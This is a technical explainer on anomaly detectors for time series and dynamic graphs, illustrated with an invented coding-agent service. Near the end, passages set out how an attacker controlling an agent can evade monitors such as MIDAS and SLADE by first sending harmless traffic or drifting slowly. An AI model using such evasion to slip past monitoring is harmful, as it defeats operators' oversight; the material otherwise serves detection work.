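A distance-based detector looks for the stretch of a series that least resembles any other. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Matrix Profile XXIV*, define the method in terms of windows of *m* consecutive values. The detector rescales each window to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then finds the distance to its nearest match elsewhere in the series:

*P*ᵢ = min *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ⱼ) over all *j* with |*i* − *j*| ≥ *m*.

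Here *T*ᵢ is the window that starts at position *i*, and *d* is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The condition on *j* excludes overlapping windows, which would match almost perfectly. The list of all these distances is the matrix profile, and the window with the largest distance is the discord. In a 20-second vibration record of 244,189 values from an industrial motor, the discord marked the moment when someone briefly applied a load. Lu and colleagues could not see that moment in the plot, even after zooming in.

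The user mainly has to choose the window length, *m*. Yeh, Der and colleagues (2024) found in their experiments for *Matrix Profile for Anomaly Detection on Multidimensional Time Series* that accuracy varied greatly for short windows and levelled off for longer ones. They advise choosing *m* based on the data's periodicity and say that no default value is possible.

Rescaling makes the detector insensitive to slow drift in level, but also to faults that change only the level. If every count in an hour doubles, the hour keeps its shape and its distance to a normal hour is zero. An operator who cares about volume therefore needs a separate limit on the raw counts.

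A discord detector can also miss an anomaly that occurs twice. Suppose each normal hour at the service is at a distance of about 2 from its nearest match. A retry storm, in which agents repeat failed calls in waves, then produces an hour at a distance of 9 from its nearest match, which makes that hour the discord. If the same storm happens again the next week, the two storms become each other's nearest match, perhaps at a distance of 1, and both appear less anomalous than the normal hours.

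Lu and colleagues show this effect, informally called the "twin freak" problem, in a 94-second heart recording. The ordinary matrix profile found the only episode of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, but missed a type of premature beat that occurred several times. They suspect the problem is rare in practice, because two papers that criticised discords for it had to construct artificial data. However, their heart recording is real, and software faults are especially likely to recur because the same bug can run many times.

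The DAMP algorithm compares each window only with earlier ones, so the first occurrence of a repeated anomaly has no match. A simple search can then find the repeats. However, every harmless new pattern also scores high the first time it appears. DAMP processes up to 300,000 values a second on a desktop computer. To save time, it stops searching for a window's nearest match once it finds one closer than the largest nearest-match distance so far. As a result, only the highest peaks are exact. Other values may be too high, so an operator should not apply a fixed threshold to them.

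Yeh and colleagues instead measure the distance to the *k*-th nearest match, with *k* = 15 for data that may contain anomalies. An anomaly that occurs up to 15 times can then no longer look normal just because it matches its own copies. But a legitimate monthly billing job, which occurs 12 times in a year of data, would also look unusual. *High-performance Time Series Anomaly Discovery on Graphics Processors* (2023) describes a variant that adds up the distances to the *K* nearest matches, so one close copy removes only part of the score. If the operator has a clean reference period, the detector can search for matches only there, and *k* = 1 is usually enough.

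### Density and projection

Some detectors were designed for unordered points. To apply them to a time series, users cut the series into sliding windows and treat each window as a point, so an hour of per-minute counts becomes a point with 60 coordinates. Users can also treat each minute as a point whose coordinates are different measurements.

An isolation forest builds many random trees. Each tree takes a sample of the points, chooses a coordinate and a cutting value at random, and repeats the cuts until every point is alone. Points far from the rest usually need few cuts. The score is

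*s*(*x*) = 2^(−*h*(*x*)/*c*(*n*)),

where *h*(*x*) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate *x*, and *c*(*n*) is the average that a random tree with *n* points would need. For the usual sample of 256 points, *c* is about 10.2. A point that is alone after four cuts scores 0.76, while one that needs 10.2 cuts scores 0.5.

*TAB* (Qiu, Li et al., 2025) reports that isolation forests struggle when anomalies lie close together or when the density of the data varies. For example, if an outage affects 300 windows in the same way, those windows form a tight cluster, and isolating any one of them takes many cuts. Small samples help because each contains only a few of these windows.

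The local outlier factor handles varying density better, because it compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. But Qiu and colleagues report that it performs poorly when the points are densely packed. A faster method builds a separate histogram for each coordinate and gives rare values high scores. It misses contextual anomalies, such as 20,800 tool calls at 4 a.m. on a Sunday. Adding the hour as another coordinate does not help, because the method scores the hour and the count separately, and each is common on its own.

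Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which normal data vary most. The detector projects a new point onto those directions, whose unit vectors form the columns of a matrix *V*, and scores what the projection leaves out:

score = ‖*x* − *VV*ᵀ*x*‖².

At the invented service, tool calls and model tokens normally rise and fall together, so the main direction is the diagonal when both are measured in standard deviations from their means. If calls are 2 standard deviations above their mean and tokens are 2 below, the projection onto the diagonal is zero and the score is 2² + 2² = 8. But if both are 30 above, the point lies on the diagonal and its score is 0. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves the general result that points with zero error exist at any chosen distance from the normal data. A limit on each measurement, used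 alongside the PCA score, catches the obvious cases.

### Reconstruction

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to restore the original. For an input with *n* values, the usual score is the mean squared error of the reconstruction:

score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x̂*ⱼ)².

The user trains the network on normal windows, hoping it will reconstruct abnormal ones less accurately, but it often reconstructs them just as well. If the network has no nonlinear steps, it learns the same directions as PCA, so the proof by Bouman and Heskes applies directly. They also give a nonlinear example in which all normal points lie on a diagonal line. The simplest nonlinear network reconstructs these points perfectly, along with points on the same line far outside the normal range.

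*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) summarises earlier results as showing that autoencoders can not only extrapolate but also reconstruct points between two groups of normal data. For example, an account at the invented service might be nearly idle at night and busy during the day. If a partial outage held its activity between those levels, an autoencoder could reconstruct that activity well, even if the account never stays there in normal operation.

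Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think that a flexible autoencoder learns to copy any input. Others have shown that a narrow enough middle layer prevents this. Bouman and Heskes find that a network with a narrow layer can still reconstruct anomalies well, so narrowing the layer does not fully solve the problem. Anomalies in the training data make the problem worse, since the network learns to reconstruct them too.

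One remedy forces the network to build its output from stored examples of normal data. This limits how well it can reconstruct inputs far from that data, but Bouman and Heskes point out that it also severely worsens reconstruction in general and makes training more complex. Other designs look for unusual points in the compressed representation, but they miss anomalies that compress to nearly the same numbers as normal cases. A third approach trains the network to restore normal data from artificial anomalies, such as normal windows with added noise. How well this works depends on whether real faults resemble the artificial ones.

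Transformers, the type of network behind language models, can serve as autoencoders for time series. They use attention, a set of weights for how much each moment draws on every other moment. The Anomaly Transformer, one of the detectors that Qiu and colleagues tested, uses these weights in its anomaly score. A normal moment usually resembles many others across the window, while an anomalous one has useful links only to its immediate neighbours, so the detector counts reconstruction error more heavily at moments whose attention stays local. A fault that fills most of the window could weaken this signal, because faulty moments would then resemble many distant ones.

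### Pretrained models

All the neural detectors above need training on the series they will monitor. Pretrained time series models avoid this by first learning from large collections of other series. *Anlu* (2026) lists TimesFM, Chronos, Moirai and Toto as models for forecasting, and MOMENT as one that also fills in missing values and detects anomalies. Using such a model on a new series without further training is called zero-shot use.

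*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Uray, Messineo and colleagues, 2026) tested TimesFM on SWaT, a data set from a water treatment plant with 51 measurements, seven days of normal operation and four days with anomalies. The model used the last 100 values of each series to predict the next 32. Uray and colleagues added up the errors across all series and chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data. Even with this advantage, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was close to zero.

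The error rose sharply when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between. Once all 100 input values came from the anomaly, TimesFM predicted the abnormal behaviour as accurately as normal behaviour. Forecasting from the past hour has the same weakness, and a better forecaster makes it worse. Uray and colleagues conclude that such models are better suited to detecting changes than lasting anomalies. A low error after an alarm therefore does not show an operator that the system has recovered.

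They also scored the model's embeddings with an isolation forest, which gave an F1 of 0.480, compared with 0.833 for PCA. PCA's representation of normal behaviour is fixed, so it does not adapt to a lasting anomaly. They tested one model on one data set, and they cite a study that obtained strong results from Chronos embeddings on many data sets. The difference may come from the model, the data or the final detector, and they can't determine which from this experiment.

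Several newer methods give the model more context. *RATFM* (2025), for example, retrieves a similar series and supplies it along with the series to be forecast. In one comparison, the continuation of the retrieved series had an average similarity of 0.974 with the values to be predicted, compared with about zero for an equally long stretch of the series' own recent past. Two pretrained models detected anomalies better with such an example than in zero-shot use. However, the method needs a closely matching example, which a newly launched agent may not have.

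A model can also receive examples of anomalies. *Anlu* describes iAmTime, a model whose training examples differ in which patterns count as anomalous, so that the user's examples can define the task. An operator could in principle show it that the jump at a product launch is harmless and a retry storm is not. *Anlu* notes that in some other systems of this kind, the correct label depends only on the series itself, so the model can score well without using the examples.

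*Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) trains a model, TimeRCD, on artificial series with known anomalies instead of on forecasting. TimeRCD gave good zero-shot results, but a simple moving variance was competitive on several data sets, especially where the anomalies were changes in variance. An operator should therefore try the simple statistic before using the larger model.

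### Many series at once

A fault may show up in one series out of hundreds, or only in the relationship between series. Adding up the scores of all series can bury the first kind, and Yeh and colleagues demonstrate this with eight series of which one contains an anomaly. The sum peaks in the wrong place. Taking the largest distance instead solves this problem, but the order of operations matters. Let *D*(*i*, *j*, *k*) be the distance between the windows at times *i* and *j* in series *k*. The detector can compute either

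maxₖ minⱼ *D*(*i*, *j*, *k*) or minⱼ maxₖ *D*(*i*, *j*, *k*).

The left-hand formula matches each series separately to its most similar earlier moment. If tool calls rise while tokens fall, the calls may match last Monday morning and the tokens last Friday evening, so neither looks unusual. The right-hand formula matches all series to the same earlier moment. In this example, no earlier moment had both rising calls and falling tokens, so the score is high.

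Deng and Hooi's Graph Deviation Network learns such relationships from normal data. It represents each series by an embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. Each series then gets links from the *k* series with the most similar embeddings. To predict its next value, the network combines the last few values of the series with those of its linked neighbours and gives each neighbour a learned weight. For series *i* at time *t*, the score is

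*a*ᵢ(*t*) = (|*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ| − *M*ᵢ) / *R*ᵢ,

where *M*ᵢ is the median error for that series and *R*ᵢ is the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its errors. A few extreme errors affect these two measures less than they would a mean and standard deviation. The score for the whole system is the largest *a*ᵢ(*t*), because an anomaly may affect only one series. After smoothing, the detector raises an alarm if this score exceeds the highest value it reached on separate normal data.

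One of their tests used a model water distribution system with 127 measurements. An attack falsified the readings of a flow sensor but kept them within its normal range, so a limit on that sensor alone would have missed it. Flow and the status of a nearby valve normally rise together, so when the false readings rose, the network predicted that the valve status would rise too. The valve status did not change, and the large prediction error raised an alarm. The healthy valve had the highest score and the attacked sensor was one of its linked neighbours, so an operator who looked only at the top-scoring series would have investigated the wrong part.

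Deng and Hooi also removed parts of the network to see which mattered. On SWaT, giving all neighbours equal weight reduced the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.68, while linking every series to every other reduced it only to 0.78. The learned weights contributed more than the choice of links. Comparisons with other methods are less certain. Deng and Hooi report an F1 of 0.23 for PCA on SWaT, but Uray and colleagues quote 0.833 from another study, which would be higher than the Graph Deviation Network's 0.81. Differences in data preparation and thresholds may explain much of the gap.

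Taking the largest score brings back the problem of many checks. A healthy series like that of account A17 has an error above 35 calls about once in 2,150 minutes. With 500 such series, all independent, at least one has an error that large in about one minute out of five. A counter that almost never changes has an interquartile range close to zero, so a single event gets an enormous score unless the user sets a minimum for *R*ᵢ. Ray, Lakdawala and colleagues (2021) add in *Learning Probabalistic Graph Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* that the network estimates its own uncertainty poorly, so a large error may only mean that the value was hard to predict.

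Relationships between series also change. If a new release halves the number of tokens per tool call, the learned relationship between the two series no longer holds, and anomaly scores stay high until someone retrains the network. Ho and colleagues favour graphs that adapt to such changes, but note that adaptive methods need large amounts of training data.

### Thresholds from extreme value theory

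Each of these scores still needs a threshold. *FourStat* (2026) describes common rules for setting one, including a limit based on the mean and standard deviation of the training scores, and an upper quantile, such as the score that 99.9% of training cases stay below. A limit in standard deviations gives a predictable false-alarm rate only if the shape of the distribution is known. For the 500 series above, a limit of 4.8 standard deviations gives one false alarm a day if the scores follow a bell curve, but more than 1,000 if they follow a heavier-tailed curve with the same standard deviation (Student's *t* with five degrees of freedom). A quantile requires no assumption about shape, but 10,000 past scores are too few to estimate the one-in-a-million level.

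Extreme value theory offers a way to extrapolate. It rests on a theorem which, as *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) explains, covers most common distributions. If *t* is high enough, the amounts by which scores exceed it approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(*X* > *t* + *y*, given *X* > *t*) ≈ (1 + *γy*/*σ*)^(−1/*γ*).

The scale *σ* measures the typical size of the excess, and the shape *γ* measures how heavy the tail is. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, built the SPOT method (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold) on this result. It works as follows:

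1. Collect *n* initial scores and set *t* at a high quantile, such as the 98th percentile. Let *N* be the number of scores above *t*.
2. Fit *γ* and *σ* to the excesses over *t*.
3. Choose a risk *q*, the chance that a normal score should have of raising an alarm, and compute the alarm threshold *z* = *t* + (*σ*/*γ*)[(*qn*/*N*)^(−*γ*) − 1].
4. Raise an alarm for each new score above *z*, and leave that score out of the fit. If a score lies between *t* and *z*, add it to the excesses and update *z*.

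Siffer and colleagues present *q* as the main parameter and say the method makes no assumption about the distribution. Suppose 200 of the first 10,000 scores for account A17 exceed *t* = 2.4, with *σ* = 0.4 and *γ* close to 0. The formula then becomes *z* = *t* + *σ* log(*N*/(*qn*)). With *q* = 1/10,000, the threshold is 2.4 + 0.4 × log 200, or about 4.5. If *γ* were 0.2, it would be about 6.2. A few real anomalies among the initial scores can make the tail look that much heavier, and the detector may then miss later anomalies because the threshold is higher. The fit can also fail outright, as it did for some methods in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection*.

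SPOT depends on the tail of the score distribution staying the same. Suppose a new kind of agent makes the traffic burstier and doubles *σ* to 0.8, while 2% of scores still exceed *t*. The chance of a score crossing 4.5 rises from 0.01% to 0.14%. Across 500 series, false alarms rise from 72 to about 1,000 a day. If the tail becomes lighter instead, the threshold is too high and the detector misses faults that a refitted threshold would catch.

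The updates correct this only slowly. SPOT treats the largest 7% of the new excesses as alarms, so the scores that would best reveal the heavier tail never enter the fit. The old excesses also stay in the fit, and after a year at one score a minute there are about 10,500 of them, while a week under the new conditions adds only about 200. DSPOT, a variant for drifting data, subtracts a moving average first, according to *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021). This helps when the level changes but not when the spread or the heaviness of the tail does. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) multiplies SPOT's threshold by a manually chosen factor, so *q* is no longer the expected rate of false alarms.

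*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) refits the tail in each new window of data, so old excesses don't affect the fit. It uses the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 excesses, so a window needs about 1,500 scores. To avoid sudden jumps, the threshold moves only 5% of the way towards its new value in each window. If the tail changes abruptly, the threshold therefore takes 14 windows to cover half the distance to the right level. That is about two weeks if the windows don't overlap and there is one score a minute. According to the paper, its target probability is not a guaranteed false positive rate.

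## How dynamic graph detectors work and where each fails

Time series detectors usually have a long record for each series, but graph detectors rarely have one for each link. At the invented coding-agent service, most pairs of an agent and an outside host have few contacts or none, and there are too many possible pairs to keep a separate series for each. Some detectors therefore count links in a compressed table, while others learn a list of numbers that summarises each node's past behaviour.

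### Counting links in fixed memory

*MIDAS* (Bhatia, Hooi and colleagues, 2019) detects sudden groups of similar links, such as a flood of requests to one host. It scores each link on arrival using two counts of contacts between the link's two nodes: *a*, the number in the current interval, and *s*, the total so far, including that interval.

Storing an exact count for every pair takes more memory as the graph grows, so MIDAS uses a count-min sketch, a table of counters with a fixed number of rows and columns. Each row has its own hash function, which turns the name of a pair into a column number. When coder-1 contacts the package registry, the function for row 1 might give column 17 and the function for row 2 column 802, and MIDAS adds 1 to both counters. To estimate the count later, it looks up the same two counters and takes the smaller value. Other pairs that share a counter can only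 raise it, so the estimate is never too low.

The table must be large enough for the traffic. Bhatia and colleagues tested two rows of about a thousand columns. The invented service makes 1.25 million tool calls an hour, so each counter in a table that size would collect about 1,200 of them, and one agent's 24 contacts would barely change the count. Six rows of 3.4 million columns would keep the hourly error to at most one call with at least 99.5% probability, and would use only about 80 MB. The totals are harder to keep accurate because they never reset. After a year, each counter in this larger table would hold about 3,200 calls on average. An inflated total makes the expected count too high, which hides bursts.

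To score a link, MIDAS assumes that contacts arrive at the same average rate now as in the past. After *t* intervals, the expected count is then *s*/*t* for the current interval and *s*(*t* − 1)/*t* for all earlier ones. The chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over these two groups. Any excess in the current interval is an equal shortfall in the earlier ones, so both terms contain the same squared difference:

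score = (*a* − *s*/*t*)² × [*t*/*s* + *t*/(*s*(*t* − 1))] = (*a* − *s*/*t*)²*t*² / (*s*(*t* − 1)).

Suppose an agent contacts one host 24 times this hour, which brings the total to 100 over 20 hours. The expected count is 5, and the score is 19² × 400/(100 × 19) = 76. When a link occurs once, for the first time, *a* and *s* are both 1, and the score is *t* − 1. A single first contact in hour 20 therefore scores 19, even if it is harmless.

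| Case | *a* | *s* | *t* (hours) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 5 | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Burst | 24 | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| First-ever contact | 1 | 1 | 20 | 19 |
| Burst after a year | 24 | 43,800 | 8,760 | 72 |
| First-ever contact after a year | 1 | 1 | 8,760 | 8,759 |

The score of a first contact depends only on how long the detector has been running. After a year, a first contact scores more than 100 times as high as the burst, so any threshold low enough to catch the burst also flags every new link.

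### The false-alarm bound

MIDAS comes with a theorem that bounds the probability of a false positive. The operator chooses a probability *ε*, subtracts the sketch's likely error from *a*, and recomputes the score. If the alarm limit is the 1 − *ε*/2 quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the false positive probability is at most *ε*. For *ε* = 1%, the limit is 7.88.

The proof assumes that the exact score follows a chi-squared distribution when the average rate has not changed. This is an approximation, and a common rule of thumb requires an expected count of at least 5. For a first contact in hour 20, the expected count is 0.05. From hour 9 onwards, every first contact has an exact score above 7.88, so the bound does not limit false alarms from harmless first contacts.

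The subtraction can also cause false alarms by pushing a normal count so far below its expected value that the squared difference crosses the limit. An operator can avoid this by raising alarms only for counts above the expected value. Even where the bound holds, an *ε* of 1% allows up to 300,000 false alarms a day on 30 million calls.

### Decay, node counts and filtering

At the end of each interval, the variant MIDAS-R multiplies the current counts by a fraction, such as 0.5, instead of clearing them. If a burst of 24 contacts is split evenly between two hours, MIDAS counts 12 in each, while MIDAS-R reaches at least 18 in the second. MIDAS-R also counts all the contacts of each node and reports the highest of three scores, one for the link and one for each of its two nodes. Suppose the agent contacts 20 familiar hosts once each this hour, bringing each link's total to 5. Each link scores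 only 2.4, but the agent scores 47, with *a* = 20 and *s* = 100.

Decay inflates the scores of busy links. With a fraction of 0.5, the current count of a steady link climbs to twice the link's hourly average by the end of each hour. The score then roughly equals that average, so a link with a steady 1,000 contacts an hour scores about 1,000 when nothing is wrong. The chi-squared limit no longer has its original meaning, and the theorem does not cover this variant.

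A lasting fault also raises the average that MIDAS compares it with. If the agent above keeps making 24 contacts an hour, its score falls from 76 to 7.3 after 19 hours, just below the limit of 7.88. Bhatia, Liu and colleagues call this effect "poisoning" in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection in Edge Streams* (2020) and propose MIDAS-F to reduce it. MIDAS-F compares the current count with the average of earlier intervals only, which raises the burst's score to 100. At the end of the interval, it adds the current count to the total if the score is below a limit, and otherwise adds the old average.

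The default limit in the experiments is 1,000, so the burst would still enter the total. A lower limit keeps out more faults but also more legitimate changes. If a new release permanently raises the agent's contacts above the limit, MIDAS-F never adjusts to the new level and keeps raising alarms until someone resets it. Its formula also divides by the past total, which is zero for a new link, so the software needs a special rule for first contacts.

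### Snapshot models

Count-based detectors find sudden changes in volume, but they don't check whether a link is plausible given its two nodes' other contacts. AddGraph, a snapshot model from 2019, learns which links are plausible from the data. For each node, it keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates once per snapshot.

The first step is a graph convolution, which mixes each node's numbers with those of its neighbours in the current snapshot. Suppose each node has one number: 0.2 for coder-1, 0.8 for the shell tool and 0.5 for the registry. If coder-1 used both this hour, a plain average of the three gives it 0.5. The second step combines this result with the node's previous state through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that learns how much of the old state to keep. If it keeps 80% of the old 0.2 and takes 20% of the new 0.5, the updated state is 0.26. Real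 networks give each node a list of numbers and use learned weights in both steps.

AddGraph also gives the GRU a weighted summary of the last few states, so recent behaviour can count separately from the long-term record. *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026), which studies a variant with learned weights for the neighbours, points out that the convolution starts from the accumulated states rather than from raw features. This mixes structure and history from the first step, which makes it harder to explain why a link scored high.

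A link's anomaly score is computed from the states of its two nodes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) describes how AddGraph learns to compute it without labelled anomalies. As in the benchmark of Hua and colleagues, training compares real links with generated false ones and applies a penalty unless the false link scores higher by at least a margin *γ*. With a margin of 0.5, a real link that scores 0.2 and a false one that scores 0.6 give a penalty of 0.1, so training pushes the scores further apart. Once the false link scores at least 0.5 higher, the penalty is zero and the pair no longer affects the network.

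Later snapshot models use more of the surrounding structure. Cai, Chen and colleagues argue in *Structural Temporal Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Graphs* (2020) that earlier methods learn good descriptions of single nodes but largely ignore changes in the subgraph around them. Their model extracts the neighbourhood of the link being scored from each snapshot, labels each node by its role there, and passes the sequence to a GRU. TADDY, the model in *Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Graphs via Transformer* (2021), replaces the separate convolution and recurrent steps with one transformer.

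### Intervals that are too long or too short

*Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2026) criticises snapshots for discarding fine detail about timing and delaying detection. With hourly snapshots, a thief who starts at 09:01 has 59 minutes before the model processes the first link. The model also can't distinguish 300 calls in one minute from 300 spread over the hour, unless the operator adds timing information to the links.

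Very short snapshot intervals break up sequences of events. In the invented log, planner-1 hands over to coder-1 at 09:41:09, and coder-1 sends data to filedrop at 09:42:03. With one-minute snapshots, these links fall into different graphs, so no single convolution covers both and only the recurrent state can connect them. A window of five snapshots covers five minutes, compared with five hours for hourly snapshots, and the model must update its states 1,440 times a day instead of 24.

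MIDAS has the same difficulty because it counts by interval, even though it scores every link on arrival. For the link with 100 contacts in 20 hours, one-minute intervals make *t* = 1,200, and a single ordinary contact scores 10, above the limit of 7.88. Day-long intervals miss the burst. If the agent normally makes 96 contacts a day, 20 extra ones on day 20 score only 3.9. An operator can run several interval lengths side by side, but this means more tests and more false alarms.

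### Temporal Graph Networks

Rossi, Chamberlain and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Graph Networks for Deep Learning on Dynamic Graphs*, do without intervals. A Temporal Graph Network (TGN) keeps a memory for each node, again a list of numbers, and updates it after every event that involves the node. Take line 5 of the invented log, in which coder-1 sends 51,200 bytes to filedrop:

1. The network builds a message for coder-1 from coder-1's memory, filedrop's memory, the 54 seconds since coder-1's previous event, and the features of the link, such as the number of bytes. It builds a similar message for filedrop.
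2. A GRU combines each message with the node's old memory to produce the new one.
3. When the network needs an up-to-date description of a node, it computes an embedding from the node's memory and those of its recent partners. Attention weights determine how much each partner contributes.

In symbols, the update for node *i* after contact with node *j* is

*s*ᵢ ← GRU([*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ, Δ*t*, *e*ᵢⱼ], *s*ᵢ),

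where *s* now stands for a memory, Δ*t* is the time since node *i*'s last event and *e*ᵢⱼ holds the link's features. The third step helps with nodes that have been idle. Their own memory is out of date, but some of their partners have probably been active since.

The attention step also needs the time since each contact. TGN encodes this gap as several numbers, using a method from *Inductive Representation Learning on Temporal Graphs* (2020). A simple version uses cosines with different speeds, such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01 radians per minute. A gap of 5 minutes then becomes (0.28, 0.88, 1.00), and a gap of 60 minutes becomes (−0.95, 0.96, 0.83). The fastest cosine separates gaps of a few minutes, and the slowest separates gaps of hours.

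TGN processes events in batches for efficiency, and Rossi and colleagues settled on 200 events per batch. At the invented service, a batch covers little more than half a second of traffic, but TGN processes every event in it using the same memory, which doesn't include the batch's earlier events. If a runaway agent makes 150 calls within one batch, the standard setting keeps only the agent's last message. Averaging the messages was slightly more accurate in their tests but more than three times slower. Neither method records the number of calls, so a plain counter is still useful alongside the network.

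Rossi and colleagues trained their TGN to predict which links come next, so detecting anomalies with it takes an extra step. An operator could treat links with a low predicted probability as anomalous, or train a classifier on the embeddings, which requires labelled anomalies.

### SLADE

*SLADE* (Lee, Kim and Shin, 2024) adapts node memories to find anomalous nodes without labels or false links. It assumes that a normal node keeps a stable pattern of contacts over a long period, and that its recent contacts are enough to reconstruct that pattern. The network therefore learns to change a node's memory as little as possible between updates, and to regenerate the memory from the node's recent contacts when it is hidden. In both tasks the network must also keep the memories of different nodes apart, since otherwise it could give every node the same memory.

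The score measures how badly each task fails for a node:

score = [(1 − sim(*s*, *s*′)) + (1 − sim(*ŝ*, *s*))] / 4,

where *s* is the current memory, *s*′ the previous one and *ŝ* the regenerated one. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it runs from −1 to 1 and the score from 0 to 1. An account with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.075. If someone steals the account and the similarities fall to 0.5 and −0.2, it scores 0.425.

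SLADE computes this score before it processes the node's next contact. If the thief's first action is to send the source code to an outside host, the score at that moment reflects only the owner's past behaviour. SLADE is better suited to accounts that misbehave repeatedly, like the artificial spammers Lee and colleagues added to email data. Each spammer sent bursts of ten messages to random recipients.

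Lee and colleagues partly justify their assumptions by arguing that abnormal nodes avoid repeating themselves because repetition increases the risk of detection. That may be true of fraudsters, but an agent stuck in a loop repeats the same call thousands of times. Lee and colleagues still expect SLADE to catch consistent anomalies, because a network of limited size learns the common patterns first and reconstructs rare ones poorly. But the spammers in their test chose new recipients for each burst, so the test does not settle whether SLADE would flag a loop with a single partner.

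SLADE also treats every node as normal during training, so a fault that affects most agents becomes part of the normal pattern.

### Sampled neighbourhoods and a few labels

In *A Generalizable Anomaly Detection Method in Dynamic Graphs*, Yang, Zhao and Shen (2024) propose GeneralDyG, which uses one design to detect both anomalous nodes and anomalous links. For each node or link, it collects earlier events within a few steps in the graph and arranges them in groups by distance, with special markers between groups and chronological order within each. A graph network alternates between updating nodes from their links and links from their nodes. A transformer then combines the results with the original sequence to assess whether the node or link is anomalous. Yang and colleagues want a design that needs little adjustment between data sets, and they criticise earlier methods that ignore link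 features or exact times.

Sampling a neighbourhood takes less computation than processing the whole graph, but nodes with many connections limit the savings. At the invented service, almost every agent uses the shell tool, so almost every other agent is within two steps of coder-1. The detector must leave most of them out, and the sampling determines whether it includes the one related agent that matters.

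These detectors learn without anomaly labels, although an operator often has a few confirmed cases from past incidents. Tian and colleagues (February 2026) try to use such cases without making the detector miss other kinds of anomaly. They argue that detectors trained without labels often give all cases scores within a narrow range, so a small change in the data can move many cases across the threshold. Detectors trained on a few labels instead overfit to the known anomalies.

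SDGAD works with any event-stream model that produces node embeddings. It computes a node's embedding with and without the current event and keeps the difference. An event that fits the node's recent history should change the embedding little. Training then pushes the differences for normal events into a thin shell between two spheres, with radii of about 0.92 and 0.98 in the recommended setting, and pushes any labelled anomalies outside the larger sphere. The method uses an inner sphere because points in a high-dimensional space tend to collect near the surface of a ball, leaving the interior almost empty. With only an outer limit, that interior would also count as normal, and anomalies could land there.

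A normalizing flow, a reversible network that can compute the probability of each point, then models the normal differences. Simply flagging the least probable few per cent would miss some anomalies, because such networks sometimes give them a high probability. Tian and colleagues therefore adjust the boundary further during training. Labelled cases can help at both stages, but the method also runs without them.

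### Nodes without a history

Almost all of these detectors handle new nodes poorly. TGN and SLADE start every new node with a memory of zeros, so a harmless package server and a drop site for stolen data begin with identical records and differ only in their features and the nodes they interact with. SDGAD has no earlier events to compare with a new node's first event, so that event may produce a large difference simply because it is the first. AddGraph has no learned state for a node that was absent before.

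SLADE tends to give new and rarely active nodes high scores because their memories are still changing quickly. Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage, since such accounts misbehave more often in several of their data sets, perhaps because their owners lose little from a ban. The same bias would cause false alarms on the day of a product launch, when thousands of legitimate accounts are new.

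One remedy is to group new nodes by type. For example, the service could treat all hosts it has never seen before as a single node, "new host", and count each agent's contacts with it. For an agent that contacts one new host an hour, *a* = 1, *s* = 20 and *t* = 20, so MIDAS gives a score of 0 instead of 19. An agent contacting a new host for the first time would still score 19. However, MIDAS would miss theft through a new host if the agent often contacts new hosts anyway.

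### Attackers who first behave normally

If a detector learns its baseline from a node's own past, an attacker who controls the node can shape that baseline. Suppose an attacker controls an agent at the service and has it send harmless files to filedrop 20 times an hour for a week. When the agent starts sending stolen code at the same rate, *a* equals *s*/*t* and MIDAS gives a score of 0. A model that also receives the number of bytes can detect larger files, but the attacker can make the harmless files large too.

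The first part of SLADE's score also misses gradual change. If each update turns the memory by 5 degrees, its similarity to the previous memory is 0.996, which adds only 0.001 to the final score. After 18 such updates, the memory is at right angles to its starting direction. The second part may not help, because SLADE regenerates the memory from recent contacts, which have also drifted. Comparing the memory with a copy from a month ago, or comparing the agent with others that do the same job, would reveal the change but would also flag agents whose work has legitimately changed.

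### False links that are too easy

The invented links used for training may differ from real anomalies in ways that make them easy to recognise. At the coding-agent service, accounts link to agents, and agents link to other agents, tools or hosts. Suppose 45% of nodes are accounts, 45% are agents and 10% are tools or hosts. If training picks each link's source and destination at random, about 55% of the pairs are of a type that never occurs in the log, such as a tool contacting an account. The network can reject these without learning anything about how agents behave. Drawing only pairs of permitted types makes the task harder, but it still gives no examples of misbehaviour between nodes that have interacted before.

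Rossi and colleagues' results show how far the two tasks can differ. On Reddit data, their network predicted links with an average precision of 98.7%, but a classifier on the same kind of embeddings identified users who were about to be banned with an AUROC of only 0.67, even though it was trained with labels. Tian and colleagues similarly argue that artificial anomalies in general come from rules of thumb, with little assurance that they match real ones.

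### Changes that affect whole groups

A detector that scores each node and link separately can raise thousands of alarms for one cause. If the service moves all its agents from one package registry to another, every agent gets a new link on the same morning. The operator needs to group the alarms by their common host to see that they come from a single event.

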